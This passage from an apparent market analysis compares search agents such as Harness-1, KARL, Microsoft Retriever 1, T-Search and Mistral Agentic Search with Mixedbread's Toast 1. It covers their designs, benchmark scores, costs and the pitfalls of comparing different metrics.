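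### Harness-1 moves the bookkeeping out of the model

Some of the researchers behind Context-1 went on to build Harness-1 from the same base model. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, argue that a search agent shouldn't have to spend its effort remembering what it has already seen. Their harness keeps those records and shows the model a compact version at every turn. It includes:

- the documents found so far
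- a shortlist of up to 30 documents, each tagged by importance
- names and dates that appear in several documents
- claims that the agent has checked against the text

The harness puts the top eight results of the first successful search on the shortlist. The model then adds, removes and re-tags documents, and the final shortlist is the agent's ranked result. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 899 searches by GPT-5.4, then used reinforcement learning on questions about US company filings. The weights are on Hugging Face.

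Harness-1 averaged 0.730 recall over eight tests, compared with 0.603 for Context-1, 0.709 for GPT-5.4 and 0.764 for Opus 4.6. Part of Harness-1's advantage comes from its harness, because the frontier models used Context-1's harness. The researchers estimate that their harness adds about 4 points of recall with the same model.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that Harness-1 learned general search skills, because its lead over Context-1 was about twice as large on tests unrelated to its training. However, Tongyi DeepResearch, another open agent, often did better than Context-1 on those unrelated tests. Against the best small open model on each test, Harness-1's average lead was smaller on the unrelated tests (about 4 points) than on the related ones (about 8).

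There is better evidence that the harness itself matters. When the researchers switched off all its aids on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the same trained model's recall fell by 12%. Some of that drop was to be expected, since the model had learned to rely on the aids.

### KARL and Microsoft Retriever 1

Databricks and Microsoft have trained search agents for their own data platforms. *KARL* (2026), a Databricks paper, describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning on artificial data to answer questions from company documents. The researchers found that training on several kinds of search generalised better than training for one benchmark. KARL beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on KARLBench when it made three parallel attempts, and it needed ten to match Opus 4.6. Databricks had no public models on Hugging Face in June 2026, so customers couldn't download KARL there.

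Databricks' *Adaptive Instructed-Retriever* presents another trained agent, which returns evidence. The agent learns how many steps each request needs, up to a fixed maximum. Databricks says it matches leading models from other companies in half the time.

Microsoft released Retriever 1 as a preview on 17 November 2026. It runs only on Microsoft's servers, as part of Foundry IQ, a service that connects AI agents to company documents. Retriever 1 can search alone or pass hard queries to a larger model. Microsoft tested both options with GPT-6.1 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol:

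| Set-up | Evidence recall | Median wait | 95% finish within | GPT-6.1 Sol tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium search effort | 71% | 5.09 s | 10.53 s | 8,873 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low search effort | 61% | 2.48 s | 5.63 s | 836 |
| Retriever 1, with Sol for hard queries | 64% | 0.76 s | 7.14 s | 1,453 |
| Retriever 1 alone | 61% | 0.83 s | 1.56 s | 0 |
| Minimal search, no agent | 56% | 0.50 s | 0.62 s | 0 |

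Microsoft advertises waits more than six times shorter, a figure that holds for the median query. Retriever 1 handled 80% of the queries alone, so the median query never reached GPT-6.1 Sol. For the slowest queries, the wait fell by only about a third. Retriever 1 also found less evidence than GPT-6.1 Sol did at medium effort, so Microsoft offers faster but somewhat worse search, whereas Mixedbread claims to match the frontier models.

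### Two agents from the same base as Toast 1

At least two other groups have made search agents from Toast 1's base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. T-Search, the closer substitute of the two, returns a ranked list of passages with a short reason for each. T-Tech reports that when T-Search merged three runs, its first ten results contained 61.3% of the relevant items, averaged over seven English and Russian tests. That was a higher score than larger open models such as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 achieved.

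The other agent searches code. Yu and Phillips (2026), in *Post-training open-weight models for large-scale code search*, describe how their company, Applied Compute, trained it with the search-database company turbopuffer. They used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 open-source repositories. In one type of task, the agent answers a detailed question about a single project hidden among up to 1,000. In the other, it finds projects that use a certain design pattern, which is difficult with grep because the pattern has no fixed wording.

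For the second task, the agent is told that there are K matching projects to find, and its score is:

precision = correct projects / max(projects named, K)

If K is 5, an agent that names three projects, all correct, scores 0.6, while one that names ten, five of them correct, scores 0.5. The agent therefore has to search widely but name only projects it has good evidence for. A separate penalty discourages long answers and extra turns.

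This agent writes answers that cite blocks of code. Yu and Phillips report "impressive search quality" at a fraction of the cost and waiting time of most frontier models. They tested it on their own code tasks, so the results are not direct evidence of how well Toast 1 searches contracts or financial reports. But the two projects show that competitors can start from the same base model as Mixedbread, so that choice gives it no lasting advantage. Toast 1 has to stand out through its training, search engine and service.

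### Mistral's alternative is to train nothing

Mistral released Agentic Search on 20 August 2026, a week after Toast 1. It gives an ordinary model five tools for searching a collection, opening a document, moving to a page or section, reading it, and looking for an exact pattern. Mistral's *Introducing Agentic Search* says the tools need no fine-tuning, and they work with a customer's existing index.

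In one of Mistral's examples, the task is to find total US defence spending for calendar year 1953. A single search returned bulletins that covered only part of the year. With the tools, the model searched again using later dates, found a February 1954 bulletin with all twelve monthly figures, and read the page. It needed three tool calls.

Mistral reports that its tools raised the share of correct answers from 26.7% with a single search to 86% on FinanceBench, a test on company filings, and from 6.3% to 51.9% on OfficeQA Pro. A single search is a weak baseline for OfficeQA Pro because the evidence may be spread over several bulletins. The results show that searching in steps helps, but they don't show whether a general model with good tools does better than a trained search agent.

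The main difference for a customer is that Mistral's approach has the general model read every passage, at that model's price, instead of leaving the reading to a cheaper model. Mistral's tools also run on a customer's own servers, which may suit companies that can't send files to another provider.

### How the designs differ

The table compares Toast 1 with the rivals whose base models are public.

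| Agent | Base model | Training | Returns | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SID-1 | Qwen3-14B | Reinforcement learning | Ranked documents | Waitlist or Baseten |
| Context-1 | gpt-oss-20b | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Ranked documents | Open weights |
| Harness-1 | gpt-oss-20b | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Up to 30 ranked documents | Open weights |
| T-Search | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Ranked passages with reasons | Open weights |
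| Code-search agent | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Reinforcement learning | Answer with citations | Demonstration |
| Toast 1 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Ranked passages, an answer or both | Mixedbread's API |

Keeping track of evidence seems to matter as much as finding it. On LongSeal, where each question has one correct document, Jiang and colleagues found that Context-1 came across that document for 86% of questions but returned it for only 56%. Harness-1 came across it for 94% and returned it for 89%. The two agents share a base model, so Harness-1's explicit shortlist probably helped, though their training also differed. Toast 1's harness removes duplicates, but the model has to keep track of promising passages itself.

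Toast 1 and Context-1 both prune whole passages instead of summarising them, though Chroma suggests that very long searches may need some summarising. Harness-1 shows the model only the four sentences of each result that best match the query and stores the full text outside the model's context. The agent can therefore reopen a document that turns out to matter, which is difficult for Toast 1 after pruning.

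Most of these agents return a list and leave the answer to another model. Chroma prefers this partly because it makes mistakes easier to trace. If an agent both searches and answers, a wrong answer could come from missing evidence or from poor reasoning. Toast 1 can return a list or write the answer itself, which is convenient for a developer who doesn't want to run a second model.

The agents also differ in how much they depend on one search engine. SID trained its agent with several search methods, on collections ranging from 5,000 abstracts to the whole internet. Retriever 1 works only inside Foundry IQ, but customers there can use keyword, vector or hybrid indexes. Microsoft reports that adding Retriever 1 to searches of these indexes raises evidence recall by 8 to 11 points. Mixedbread lets customers connect Toast 1 to almost any engine but hasn't published a comparable figure.

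### Which scores can be compared with Toast 1's?

Toast 1's search scores can be compared directly only with those of the general models in Mixedbread's own tests. Makers of rival search agents use some of the same benchmarks, but with different metrics, search engines and limits.

The measure alone can change a score greatly, as Context-1's three published results on BrowseComp-Plus show:

| Tested by | What the score appears to measure | Context-1's score |
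| --- | --- | --- |
| Chroma | Questions for which it returned the answer | 0.87 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Share of the answer documents it returned | 0.618 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Share of all relevant documents it returned | 0.500 |

Toast 1's 0.805 on this benchmark is a fourth kind of score, because it also depends on the order of the documents. Comparing it with 0.87 or 0.500 therefore doesn't show whether Toast 1 is better or worse than Context-1.

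LongSeal comes closer to allowing a comparison because each question has a single correct document, which makes recall easy to interpret. Harness-1 returned that document for 89% of the questions, in a list of up to 30. Toast 1's default score of 0.682 means it ranked the document in its top ten for at least 68% of them, and possibly many more, so either agent could be better.

Chroma found that some documents labelled as misleading in LongSeal contain correct information. An agent that ranks one of them first loses points for a reasonable choice, so the labels might explain part of Toast 1's deficit against Claude Opus 5 on this test. But Opus 5 was scored against the same labels, and there is no sign that the errors favoured it.

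Scores on OfficeQA Pro are especially easy to confuse. Mistral's 51.9% is the share of questions answered correctly, while Toast 1's 0.491 measures how well it ranked the evidence pages. A better comparison for Mistral's figure is the 64.42% of questions that Codex answered correctly with Mixedbread Search, before Toast 1 existed. But the two companies used different models, so the difference is weak evidence about their search tools.

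Mixedbread mentions SID-1 and Context-1 in a footnote as related work but gives no scores for them. It could have tested Context-1 and T-Search, since both had open weights by the time Toast 1 launched. An outside researcher could now run these two and Harness-1 on the same index as Toast 1, with each agent in the harness it was trained in, and score the results on both recall and nDCG@10. This would be more useful to a buyer than another comparison with frontier models, because small open agents more obviously compete with Toast 1 on price.

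### The models that replaced Opus 5 and Sol

The two frontier models in Mixedbread's headline now have cheaper successors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists an intermediate version, GPT-6.1 Sol, among the platform's September updates. Mixedbread's evaluation page still shows results from August 2026, which don't include any of these three models.

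The new models could easily overtake Toast 1 if they search better. Toast 1's default setting led Opus 5 by only 0.016 on BrowseComp-Plus, so Opus 5.5 would take the lead with a small improvement over Opus 5. Toast 1's lead was larger on LongSeal, where GPT-5.6 Sol trailed it by 0.065.

But newer models aren't always better at searching. In Chroma's tests on BrowseComp-Plus, Opus improved from 0.87 with version 4.5 to 0.91 with version 4.6, while Sonnet fell from 0.87 to 0.83 between the same versions. Sonnet's score on LongSeal also fell, from 0.82 to 0.75. Chroma ran these models with a tight context limit, which may have affected each of them differently.

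In Microsoft's results, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, searching at medium effort, used 8,873 tokens, apparently per query, and took about five seconds. Those tokens would cost 2 to 3 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, if no more than a tenth of them were output. In Mixedbread's tests, Toast 1 cost 2.4 to 4.4 cents per query and took seven to eight seconds.

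Microsoft's results suggest that a frontier model can search quickly and cheaply when the task is simple and the system around it limits how much it reads. They don't show that the newer Sol models match Toast 1 on price or speed, because Microsoft's questions may have needed much less searching, and Toast 1 would also cost less on easy questions. Toast 1's largest savings are more likely to come on long searches like those in BrowseComp-Plus.

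Mixedbread doesn't appear to have replaced Toast 1. Its price list still included the model on 1 December, and its evaluation page lists no later version.
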